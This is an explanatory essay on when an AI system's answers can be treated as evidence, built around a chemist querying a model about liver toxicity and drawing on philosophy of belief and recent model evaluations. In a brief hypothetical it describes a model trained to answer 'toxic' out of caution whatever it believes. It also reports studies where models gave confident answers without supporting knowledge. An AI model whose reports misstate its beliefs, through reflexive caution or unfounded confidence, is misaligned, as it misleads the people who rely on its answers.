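# Treating an AI System's Beliefs as Evidence About the World

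## What it means to treat a system's belief as evidence

Treating a system's belief as evidence means reasoning from "the system believes that p" to "p is probably true", where p is any claim about the world. People reason this way about one another all the time. For example, a mechanic's belief that the brakes are worn is a good reason to think they are. Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. They create new uses for this inference because they will answer almost any question, including many that no person has settled.

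Suppose a chemist has designed a compound that nobody has tested. She asks a language model whether it is toxic to the liver, and the model answers yes. She has good reason to want another source of evidence. *Analysis of Prompt Engineering for Drug Toxicity Prediction* (MacGregor, Welgamage Don and Bartlett, 2026) notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and that toxicity is one of the main causes. Animal tests are a weak guide because liver toxicity in animals and in humans agrees only about 55% of the time on average, according to *Recent advances in AI-based toxicity prediction for drug discovery*. The chemist needs to know how much she has learned about the compound from the model's "yes".

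### Two uses of one remark

She may well tell a colleague that the model believes the compound is toxic. This is a belief attribution, a claim that a person or system believes a particular proposition. One use of a belief attribution is to predict the model's behaviour. If she rephrases her question, the model will probably answer yes again. If the model also picks compounds for a robot to synthesise, it will probably pass this one over. She can check these predictions by watching what the model does next, without finding out whether the compound is toxic.

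She also uses the remark to learn about the compound, and only a test of the compound can show whether she was right to do so. Success in predicting a system's answers doesn't prove that its beliefs are a guide to anything else. A model might answer "toxic" for every molecule with a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) and for no others. Attributing to it the belief that these molecules are toxic would predict its answers perfectly, whether or not nitro groups damage the liver. Another model might be hard to predict because it often changes its answer when asked about the same compound again, yet still do much better than chance over a thousand compounds.

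### How strong the evidence is

A report is evidence for a claim if the report is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated this rule as a law of likelihood. In the paraphrase given in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), data support one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds 1. A ratio of exactly 1 means the report is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim. When both probabilities are objective, the ratio objectively measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains.

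Some invented figures show how this works for the chemist. Say that 10% of compounds like hers are toxic to the liver, and that the model answers "toxic" for 80% of the toxic ones and for 15% of the others. The likelihood ratio of a "toxic" answer is 0.80 / 0.15, or about 5.3. To update, she multiplies the odds she started with by the ratio:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

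Her starting odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Multiplying them by 5.3 gives odds of about 0.59, or a probability of about 37%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such compounds, 100 are toxic, and the model flags 80 of them. The other 900 are harmless, and the model flags 135 of them. So 80 of the 215 flags, or about 37%, are correct.

So the "yes" is still more likely wrong than right, although it has nearly quadrupled the probability of toxicity. A "no" would have had a ratio of 0.20 / 0.85, about 0.24, and lowered the probability from 10% to about 2.5%. Hacking later doubted that a given ratio means the same amount of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* treats this as a real problem that can be solved. The chemist can ignore it for now, since she is only multiplying odds within a single problem.

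### Reliability belongs to a source on a kind of question

A source's reliability is its tendency to be right about a given kind of question in a given set of circumstances. Epistemologists use a similar definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a way of forming beliefs is reliable when most of the beliefs it produces are true, with the required share left vague but well above half. Conee and Feldman, two critics of reliabilism, add that this share must be high across the situations people typically meet.

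A source can be right most of the time and still be uninformative. A program that always answered "not toxic" would classify 90% of the chemist's compounds correctly, but its answers would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Her model classifies only 84.5% correctly, yet it is far more useful. She therefore needs both rates, the 80% and the 15%, rather than a single accuracy figure.

Measurements show that the value of a system's belief as evidence depends on the kind of question. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Google models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families to predict properties of molecules without worked examples. For the four sets of compounds below whose values the models had not clearly memorised, they described each molecule only by its structure, written as a line of text. A correlation of 0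 means no relation between the predictions and the measured or computed values, and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the models had to predict | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Atomic weights, which the models had memorised | 1.00 |
| Boiling points listed on Wikipedia, mostly memorised | 0.88 |
| Solubility in water | 0.78 |
| Lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fats) | 0.39 |
| Antiviral potency, from data published after the models' training | 0.37 |
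| Atomization energy (the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms) | 0.01 |

This table is not a useful measure of how reliable these models are on chemistry. Even the bottom row varies across models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 0.53 and the others near zero.

A model's reliability also varies between kinds of toxicity. In *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on twelve laboratory assays from a public toxicity challenge. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen active compound gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.703 overall and between 0.625 and 0.829 on individual assays. The specialised system that won the challenge in 2015 scored 0.846. A model with the chemist's invented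 rates of 80% and 15% would score 0.825, so those rates are generous for a general model of that generation working from structure alone. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be tested.

The circumstances in which a system is asked a question matter as much as the subject, and they include how the question is worded. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) includes results for GPT-4o, by now an old model, on one set of yes-or-no toxicity questions under thirteen different prompts. Accuracy ranged from 5.8% to 93.0%, and ten of the thirteen prompts gave less than 20%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest that many of the prompts led the model to give the same answer for nearly every molecule, and that this answer was wrong for most of the set. If so, even the 93% may reflect little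 knowledge of chemistry, since giving the opposite answer every time would also score high.

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. He has used perception, vision, and vision of a maple in good light. Each of these has its own success rate, and it isn't obvious which rate we should use to judge his belief. The chemist's question likewise belongs to many kinds, such as questions about chemistry, about liver toxicity, about untested compounds, or about compounds with this ring system, asked in this wording. The narrower the kind, the better it fits her case, but the fewer checked answers she will find in it. She has to choose a kind, and a sensible reader of her result will ask which one she chose.

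Reliability can also change over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so a forecaster's record from that time understates how reliable forecasts are now. With language models, reliability can change suddenly when a developer replaces one version with another under the same product name.

### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and adjust those numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of each text in a vast collection. The network learns a lot of chemistry at this stage, because regularities in chemistry help to predict the next words of a chemistry paper. No text enters the collection after a date called the training cutoff. In further training, the network produces answers, and the developers score them and adjust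 the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some scores are ratings, from people or other models, of how good an answer looks. Others come from a check, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or a test that computer code has to pass. Finally, developers or users may connect the finished model to a search engine, a database or other tools, so that it can draw on material that was not in its training text.

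Search helps most where somebody has already written about the question. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) gave a model access to 1,343 drug monographs from LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference work. In *Systematic analysis of hepatotoxicity*, Bauer, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models the five most relevant abstracts on each compound and reached an AUC of 0.85 on drugs with a known risk of liver injury. They left out compounds that appeared in fewer than five publications. They also had a smaller Llama model score its own knowledge of each compound, and the score rose closely with the number of publications (a rank correlation of 0.86). The chemist's compound has no monograph or abstracts, so whatever the model gets right about it has to come from what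 the compound has in common with others.

### Where the inference can fail

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes how a cautious hearer might reason from what a speaker tells her. The speaker tells her that p, and he or others like him have mostly been right about such things, so he is probably right this time, and she concludes that p. The hearer usually takes for granted that a human speaker has beliefs and that his words express them, but she has to examine both assumptions when the speaker is a language model, and the inference can then fail at four points.

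A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a compound is toxic may not believe it. It may have no state settled enough to count as a belief, and its answer may be one draw from a spread of possible answers. MacGregor and colleagues had a small Llama model fill in chemical features for 2,294 compounds, repeating the same prompt several times, and then trained toxicity classifiers on the results. The classifiers' performance varied about as much between repetitions as between different prompts or models.

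It also matters whether the belief depends on the facts, meaning that the model would have believed something else if the facts had been different. A belief can be right without this, either by luck or because the model copied the answer. MacGregor and colleagues raise the possibility that language models in earlier studies classified known chemicals by recalling their toxicity from training text rather than predicting it. Recall is fine when the recorded answer is sound, but it is useless for a compound with no recorded answer.

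The value of a system's answer as evidence also depends on whether the report is faithful, meaning that it states the belief attributed to the system, whether or not that belief is true. Suppose the chemist's model still has beliefs with the rates given above, 80% and 15%, but further training has made it answer "toxic" out of caution in half of all cases, whatever it believes. It now flags 90% of the toxic compounds, but also 57.5% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 5.3 to about 1.6, and a "toxic" answer now raises the probability that a compound is toxic from 10% to only about 15%, even though the model's beliefs are as accurate as before.

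The last link is how the reader uses the report. The chemist may forget how rare toxic compounds are and treat a "yes" as nearly certain, or she may take a fluent answer as a sign that the system has knowledge to support it. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) show the risk of the second mistake in *Confident but unsupported*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to judge the liver risk of 47 drugs from memory. For 38 of the drugs, the researchers' literature search had found no direct evidence on liver injury, though a later audit found some for five of them. The models declined to judge those 38 only 5.3% to 33.3% of the time, depending on the model. When the prompt instead supplied the search results and told the models to abstain if these contained no direct evidence, all five abstained on all 38. The models' willingness to answer thus depended heavily on the instructions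 and was a poor sign that they had knowledge to support their answers.

When answering from memory, every model also gave some confident low-risk answers for drugs that reference lists class as harmful to the liver. These answers may not all be errors. Two expert reviewers looked at 24 low-risk answers. One found all the risk ratings clinically reasonable, while the other found 22 reasonable and flagged three of the 24 answers as too reassuring.

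In principle, the chemist could ignore the first three links. If she knew how often the model answers "toxic" for toxic and for harmless compounds, she could treat its output like a thermometer reading, without deciding whether a machine can ever be an informant, a source that tells her something, or only an instrument. But those rates can only come from compounds already tested, and she would have to assume that hers resembles them. If the model had no such record, its reliability would be unknown, and she would have the harder problem of estimating the rates as well. The less her compound resembles the tested ones, the more her conclusion rests on whether the model has a belief about it, what that belief depends on, and whether the answer expresses it.

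## Inferring a fact from someone's belief in it

People used one another's beliefs to learn about the world long before language models existed. Morton's *Saving belief from (internalist) epistemology* describes someone in a bus shelter who hears that Susanna thinks the bus is turning the corner. If he considers her a reliable source about such things, he will at least think about leaving the shelter. He is inferring something about the bus from a claim about Susanna's mind, and he needs more to support that inference than he would need to predict what she will do.

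### What a prediction can leave out

Hartry Field in "Mental Representation" (1978), Brian Loar in *Mind and Meaning* (1981) and Stephen Schiffer in "Truth and the Theory of Content" (1981) developed this contrast. They asked why a theory of the mind should treat beliefs as true or false at all. The question is pressing for functionalists, who define a belief by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in combination with desires and other states. If that role already explains what a person does, truth seems to add nothing to the explanation. The three philosophers answered that we also use other people's beliefs as a guide to the world. For that we need a belief's truth condition, which is how the world has to be for the belief to be true.

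Suppose a man in a bus shelter only wants to know whether Susanna will raise her arm to stop the bus. He needs to know only whether she is in a state that, together with her wish to catch the bus, will make her raise it. A film company's replica of the bus would have put her in the same state, and she would still have raised her arm. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) argues that for a functionalist the words "that the bus is coming" need only label a causal role. Some philosophers treat the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it would be true. Papineau points out that we could predict an action by comparing the set for a person's desire with the set for her belief about how to satisfy it, without asking whether the actual world is in either set. But to decide whether to step out into the rain for the bus, the man needs to know whether Susanna's belief that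 it is coming is true.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagines a teenager on Earth and her exact duplicate on a distant copy of Earth. Both would say "Michael Jackson struts", and both buy concert tickets, but they are talking about two different performers. If the performer on the other planet can't strut and a stuntman does it for him, the duplicate's belief is false and the teenager's is true, even though nothing relevant differs in their heads. A ticket seller can ignore this, but anyone who wants to learn about a performer from the girls' beliefs has to know which performer each belief is about.

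The two uses overlap a little. Block notes that if people avoid wide open spaces however they describe them to themselves, we can predict Fred's route from the fact that one of his options crosses an open space, without knowing whether he thinks of it as "Copley Square" or as "that". This prediction uses a fact about the place Fred is thinking of, so predicting behavior sometimes draws on the outside world as well.

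In *A Priori Convictions about Psycholgy*, Michael Devitt (2022) gives semantics the task of explaining the properties that let thoughts and words both explain behaviour and guide us to reality. A property has a semantic role if it serves either purpose, as Gert (1998) explains in a review of Devitt's book *Coming to Our Senses*. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", by contrast, treats belief attribution as a way of predicting a system. According to *awareness of belief*, he thinks the point of being aware of other people's beliefs is to co-ordinate social interaction.

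### The inference step by step

The man's reasoning, written out in full, looks like this:

1. Susanna believes that the bus is turning the corner.
2. Her belief is true if and only if the bus is turning the corner.
3. Most of Susanna's beliefs about traffic she can see are true.
4. The man knows of nothing that makes this belief an exception.
5. So the bus is probably turning the corner.

The claim about truth conditions connects Susanna's belief to a bus. A listener could do without it if she only ever had one thing to report, because he could notice that the bus tends to arrive after she shouts. But Susanna can form beliefs she has never had before, such as that a lorry has blocked the junction, and he has no past correlation to consult for those. He needs a rule that takes him from any belief of hers to the fact that would make it true, and a reason to think her beliefs are usually true.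 This is why Field, Loar and Schiffer thought that using beliefs as a guide to the world required more than causal roles.

The reliability premise has to be about a particular topic. Morton gives the example of a very near-sighted person who announces that the bus half a mile away is a 67B. A sensible hearer stays in the shelter until he can read the number himself, though he might trust the same person about what the driver said. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only probable, and further information can overturn it. Susanna may be right about traffic nine times out of ten and still be wrong today.

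The man heard about Susanna's belief from somebody else, so Morton counts three judgements of reliability: that Susanna gets such things right, that the informant is right about what she believes, and that the informant passes this on correctly. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The bus might still be coming even if one fails.

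Morton suggests that this use is close to the whole meaning of a belief attribution. On his proposal, to say that Susanna believes that p is to advise others to act as if p, to the extent that she is reliable on the topic. He admits that this leaves open what must be going on in Susanna for the attribution to be true. He also describes the difficult case of Barbara, who is psychotic and would tell us that angels are coming to sing us all to death. If attributing a belief is just reporting something on Barbara's behalf, we can truly say that she believes this, although nobody should act on it. Morton answers that people would never have established the practice of attributing beliefs if most attributions were like this one.

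### Does the inference need a theory of truth?

A deflationist about truth would object that the argument reads too much into the word "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains the view through the equivalence between "it is true that snow is white" and "snow is white". Deflationists hold that there is nothing more to say about truth than equivalences of this kind, and that true claims don't share an underlying nature in the way that mammals share an ancestry.

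Deflationists still think the word "true" is useful. Suppose Jones thinks Smith is infallible. He accepts that if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and he accepts the same for anything else Smith might say. He can sum this up as "Everything Smith says is true". Without the word "true", he would need something like "for all p, if Smith says that p, then p", and ordinary English has no pronoun that can stand in for a whole sentence in that last position. The reliability premise about Susanna could work the same way. It would sum up an endless list of claims that don't themselves mention truth, such as "if she believes the bus is coming, the bus is coming" and "if she believes the road is clear, the road is clear".

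Susanna is only mostly right, so some entries on the list are false, and we can't assert them all in the premise. This is only a minor problem for the deflationist, who can count the cases in which she believes that p and it is the case that p, using "true" as a convenient way to do so.

The harder question is whether such a list explains anything. Hilary Putnam argued that people tend to reach their goals because many of their beliefs about how to reach them are true, which looks like a law that uses the concept of truth. Deflationists answer that this, too, abbreviates a list of claims, one for each address, such as "if someone believes the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it is, she gets to the party". Philip Kitcher objects that the list misses a pattern. When somebody finds one place after another with the same map, the map's accuracy explains all of her successes together. Will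 Gamester adds that the list seems unable to distinguish coincidental from non-coincidental success. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports replies to both, and the dispute is still open. McGee (2016), in *Thought, thoughts, and deflationism*, holds that without truth conditions we have little hope of understanding speech, thought and action scientifically. He is nevertheless a deflationist about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. Field himself later leaned towards deflationism about truth, and sought to explain meaning by the computational role of mental states and what those states indicate about the world.

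The deflationist's point is correct but changes very little for the man in the shelter. Although he doesn't need to know what truth is, he needs two things that treating "true" as a logical device doesn't provide: a way to tell which sentence to put in place of p for a given state of Susanna's, and a reason to expect "if she believes that p, then p" to hold in cases that nobody has checked.

### Why a person's beliefs might be reliable

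The philosopher David Armstrong offered such a reason in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). He used a good thermometer as a model for someone who knows something without having reasoned their way to it. Given the laws of nature and how the thermometer works, it would read 20 degrees only if the temperature were 20 degrees. Armstrong held that a belief is knowledge when it has the same kind of lawlike connection to the fact.

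The thermometer comparison explains why we can trust a reading we haven't checked, because the same mercury and glass produced the readings we have checked. But that trust can be misplaced. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but it is no more informative than a program that answers "not toxic" every time. A working mercury thermometer fails below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and we couldn't learn this from a long record of correct readings in a warm room.

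A person's state, like a thermometer's reading, can be evidence for an onlooker without giving that person a reason for belief. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) considers someone who has the sensation of seeing a green light flash. He denies that the sensation justifies this person's belief that a light is flashing, but grants that those of us who know about the sensation can, under certain circumstances, say that a flashing green light is likely. Morton similarly observes that we have little insight into how we can tell that someone is annoyed, and that we can't check from the inside whether we are good at it, though other people can find out.

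Fred Dretske argued in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is the case is 1. One reason for this standard is that information should survive being passed on. If each link in a chain were only 90% reliable, the chance that all the links hold would fall to 73% after three links and about 35% after ten. Very few real sources meet the standard. The likelihood ratio keeps Dretske's idea that a signal has to vary with the facts but drops the demand for certainty. The chemist's "toxic" answer doesn't, in Dretske's sense, carry the information that her compound is toxic, but its likelihood ratio of 5.3 makes it evidence that the compound is toxic.

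Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, applied the same idea to beliefs in his essay "What Is Evidence?" (2007). He describes evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to whatever one wants to know about. Light from an untied shoelace enters someone's eye, signals travel to the brain, and the person comes to believe that the lace is untied. If the lace had been tied, the light would have been different, and so would the belief. The belief is therefore evidence about the lace, including for a friend who hears about it over the phone.

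Yudkowsky concludes that rational beliefs should spread among honest people who believe one another to be honest. If somebody says that his belief ought not to persuade such people, he is in effect admitting that it isn't tied to the facts. This conclusion depends heavily on what the hearers think of the speaker. A hearer who can't tell whether a stranger is honest or careful may reasonably be unmoved by the stranger's belief, even when it does depend on the facts, because he doesn't know that the stranger is reliable.

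Evolution gives a more general reason to expect beliefs to be reliable, but also to expect exceptions. Papineau argues that the normal biological purpose of beliefs is to guide actions so that they satisfy desires, which requires the beliefs to be true. But he accepts that some beliefs may have an additional purpose. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't be hurt, because this belief keeps them from flinching. If so, a soldier's confidence that he will come through unharmed is weak evidence that he will, even if he is good at judging distances or the weather.

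### Knowing and believing

The man's inference would have been easier if he had heard that Susanna *knows* the bus is turning the corner. "Susanna knows that p" entails p, because nobody can know something false. Philosophers call this feature factivity. "Susanna believes that p" does not entail p, and supports it only when combined with a premise about her reliability.

In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue that people attribute knowledge more readily than belief, and that they do so mainly to learn about the world from others. They identify four features of knowledge. First, it is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true. Second, it is more than true belief. If John thinks he has a house key in his pocket, but the key he has in mind fell out and a forgotten one is in his other pocket, he is right without knowing. Third, knowledge isn't tied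 to any one sense, such as sight. Fourth, others can know things that we don't. I can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper even when I have no idea.

That last feature makes attributing knowledge useful for learning. I can see that Suzy reads an Italian newspaper every morning, conclude that she knows where to buy one, and follow her. If I had to find out where the newspapers are before I could say that she knows, her knowledge would be no help to me.

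Phillips and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief, and that children understand knowledge before they understand belief. Adults also judge more quickly what someone knows than what someone believes, and some patients who have trouble representing beliefs may still be able to represent knowledge.

The primate experiments typically compare an observer who saw something happen with one who missed it. Marticorena and colleagues, in *Monkeys Represent Others' Knowledge but Not Their Beliefs* (2011), let rhesus monkeys watch a person who had seen where an object went. The monkeys looked longer when she searched in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected her to search in the right one. When the object moved without her seeing it, so that she had a false belief, the monkeys looked equally long wherever she searched, as though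 they had no expectation about where she would search.

In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), Wellman and Liu showed preschoolers what was in a closed drawer and asked whether a doll who had never looked inside knew what it contained. More children passed this test than one in which they had to say what somebody would wrongly think was in a familiar box.

The evidence is mixed. Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great Apes Anticipate That Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs* (2016), tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and found that they looked towards where a person would mistakenly search. Some experiments also suggest that infants are sensitive to false beliefs. These results are a problem for the claim that only humans represent beliefs, but less so for the idea that knowledge attribution is for learning about the world, since an animal might represent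 beliefs and still attribute knowledge for that purpose.

In *The distinctive character of knowledge*, one of 36 commentaries published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Nagel (2020) accepts the main thesis but argues that the four features don't support it. Three of them also apply to true belief, since true beliefs are true, other people can have true beliefs that we lack, and belief isn't tied to one sense. The fourth, that knowledge is more than true belief, doesn't tell us what the extra ingredient is. The experiments are similarly ambiguous. Someone who knows that a toy is in the drawer and someone who merely believes it correctly will both reach for the drawer, so an observer who expects the reach may be attributing either state. Some researchers have labelled this same condition "true belief".

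Nagel proposes that knowledge is a mental state that can only have truths as its object, and that belief is a looser state that comes from relaxing this restriction. If we recognise that someone knows where the toy is, perhaps by following her gaze, we can directly update our own view of where it is. If she only believes something, we have to work out separately what she thinks and whether it is true. For example, a cage might contain a hidden zebra and a donkey painted to look like one. A visitor who sees only the donkey will correctly report that there is a zebra in the cage, but she is in a kind of mental state that doesn't have to match reality.

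Nagel is persuasive about how we think, but we can still be wrong about who has knowledge. From the outside, the visitor looks just like someone who has seen the zebra, so an observer may wrongly credit her with knowledge. The step from "she knows that p" to p can't fail, so any error must be in the judgement that she knows. That judgement depends on the same facts about her eyesight, position and competence that would support a premise about her reliability. An inquirer who doubts that a source meets the standard for knowledge does better to say "believes" and state the reliability premise explicitly.

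### The objection from charity

The man in the shelter also assumed he knew what Susanna believed. Davidson's account of how anyone could know this raises the most serious difficulty for the inference. He imagines a radical interpreter, who at first doesn't know what a speaker's sentences mean or what she believes. The interpreter can observe which sentences she assents to and what is happening at the time. But her assent depends on both what a sentence means and what she believes, so he can't infer either from her assent alone.

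Davidson's solution, adapted from W. V. Quine, is the principle of charity: the interpreter should assign beliefs to the speaker so that most of them are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. If the speaker assents to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter takes the sentence to mean that a rabbit is there, and credits her with a true belief.

This appears to make other people's beliefs useless as evidence. Suppose the man interprets Susanna charitably. If he already thinks that the bus is turning the corner, her belief adds nothing. If he thinks it isn't, charity gives him a reason to interpret her words differently. Her beliefs would then score high for truth however poor her eyesight was, because he assigned them to her so that they would be true.

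Davidson thinks this agreement comes from more than the interpreter's generosity. He starts from the claim that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. In the simplest cases, an interpreter has to assume that a belief is about the objects and events that cause it. An interpreter who does this will find that the speaker is largely right, at least by the interpreter's standards. The two might still share mistakes, so Davidson imagines an interpreter who uses the same method but knows everything about the world. This interpreter would also find the speaker largely right, and since his standards are correct, the speaker would be largely right in fact. Davidson concludes that belief is "in its nature veridical", by which he means that any one of our beliefs may be false but they can't all be.

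If Davidson is right, an interpreter can't find a speaker mostly mistaken about the world. That is much weaker than what the man in the shelter needs. Davidson says that there is no useful way to count beliefs, and that the interpreter need not presume any particular belief to be true. He also expects to find errors where he can best explain them. A person could have many true beliefs about chairs, rain and rabbits and still be wrong about every bus more than half a mile away.

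The argument is also controversial. Morton says that most philosophers have serious doubts about Davidson's account of belief, and that Davidson never meant it to describe how people attribute beliefs in practice. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the omniscient interpreter would use charity too. If something other than charity determines what a belief is about, the omniscient interpreter would use that instead, and might find that a speaker was wrong about many things.

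Several other theories hold that a mental state's content depends on how the state is related to the world. *Naturalistic representation* (Devitt 1991) lists three relations that might determine content: what caused this particular state, what reliably causes states of its type, or what purpose natural selection gave such states. None of these depends on an interpreter's opinions, so a speaker can disagree with her interpreter about the facts.

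But appealing to reliable causes can bring the difficulty back in another form. In Papineau's example, a real ice-cream can cause the belief that there is an ice-cream in front of you, but so can a plastic one or a hologram. If the belief were about whatever causes it, it would be true in all three cases, and nobody could learn from it whether the ice-cream was real. Papineau prefers to explain what a belief is about by its purpose, because a state can fail to serve its purpose, which allows for a person to be wrong, even often.

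We can answer the objection from charity without choosing between these theories. An interpreter can settle what a speaker's words mean in cases he can check, then keep that meaning fixed in cases he can't. Suppose a visitor to a remote valley hears a farmer say "tovu" on certain mornings. Over the first twenty such mornings, he notices that rain nearly always follows, so he translates the word as "rain is coming". He can't count these mornings as proof that she forecasts well, because he picked the translation that made her right. For the next twenty, he keeps the translation fixed and records the results. She can now be wrong, so if she is usually right, he has learned that she forecasts well. When she says "tovu" under a clear sky on the forty-first morning, he takes a coat, because her belief leads him to expect rain when he otherwise wouldn't.

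Davidson allows for this, saying that once we understand someone, we can often learn what she believes without knowing what caused her to believe it. The principle of charity applies in the early stages of interpretation, and it can't require her belief to match the interpreter's opinion when he doesn't yet have one.

The visitor makes two assumptions when he takes the coat. One is that "tovu" means the same on the new morning as it did before. Perhaps the farmer has been saying that the swallows are flying low, which in this valley has gone together with rain on all forty mornings. Both translations fit everything he has checked. But if the swallows fly low one morning and no rain follows, she is wrong if "tovu" means rain, whereas if it means the swallows are flying low, she is right and he has misunderstood her. The other assumption is that whatever made her right before still works. She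 might mean rain, as he thinks, but forecast it from the smell of a wind that doesn't blow in summer.

If he only ever hears the one word, he doesn't need to decide what it means, as long as "tovu" and rain keep occurring together. He does need to interpret her words when she says something new, such as that there will be "tovu" beyond the mountains next month. He has never checked that sentence against the weather, so he has to assume that its words mean what they meant in the sentences he did check, and then ask separately whether she is any good at forecasting that far ahead. Similarly, when the chemist reads a model's first answer about an untested compound, she assumes that "toxic" means what it meant in answers about compounds with known results.

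## When a machine can be said to believe something

The chemist can't take it for granted that her model has beliefs, as the man in the bus shelter could with Susanna, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what a machine needs to believe anything. Most have looked for conditions under which attributing beliefs to a machine helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The chemist also has to ask whether a machine that meets those conditions is likely to be right.

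### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK and only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK.

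McCarthy admitted that engineers can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. But when the upstairs of his house became too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water's temperature. Both thermostats were right, and the fault was a stuck valve. Ascribing beliefs often helps a repairer most when a belief is false, because the false belief explains the fault.

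McCarthy also listed criteria for a good set of ascribed beliefs. The set should be as consistent as possible, include the obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly as information comes in, and make the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable way to pursue its goals. It should also be economical, so a stone gets no beliefs. He said explicitly that a good set contains the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, which need not be true.

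Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than this. To make the prediction, we work out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then expect it to act accordingly.

Dennett's view seems to count too many things as believers. A lectern behaves like an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes it because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit. His view also seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance, since a being that could track every particle could predict people without attributing beliefs to them. Dennett replies that such a being would miss a real pattern. Someone who overhears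 one side of a telephone call about dinner can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. The being could make the same prediction only by calculating the car's path through every junction, and it wouldn't see that many other paths would have led to the same dinner.

Dennett also explains how a machine's beliefs come to be about one thing rather than another. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it ties its states to temperature. If an engineer adds a camera that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to order fuel, the device becomes much harder to use for any other job. With enough such additions, its states can hardly be about anything but the temperature of the room. Without this connection, someone trying to learn about the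 room from an unfamiliar state of the device wouldn't know which fact the state is about.

Under Dennett's method, most of the beliefs we attribute to a system are true. His first rule is to credit the system with all the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie, and he guesses that less than a tenth of a person's beliefs fall outside the rule. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity and helps the chemist just as little. Dennett asks us to suppose that everything the Greek philosopher Democritus believed about physics was false, although his theory was coherent and had some use. Democritus would still have had vast numbers of true beliefs about things like which house he lived in and what makes a good pair of sandals. A visitor who trusted him about atoms because most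 of his beliefs were true would have been badly misled.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a view on which belief involves experience as well as behaviour. On his view, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous has a cluster of tendencies: to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them. In a blog post, *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), he calls this cluster a "dispositional stereotype". An alien with the same tendencies but a completely different brain would have the same belief. He compares beliefs to personality traits, since a person disposed to act and feel like an extravert is one, whatever her brain is like.

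On this view, a machine without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces the term "belief*" for the behavioural part alone. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it in related answers, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps to it unless given new evidence. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told him that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, and a few lines later that it was cobalt. He concluded that models of the time had beliefs* about widely known facts but not about matters like this one.

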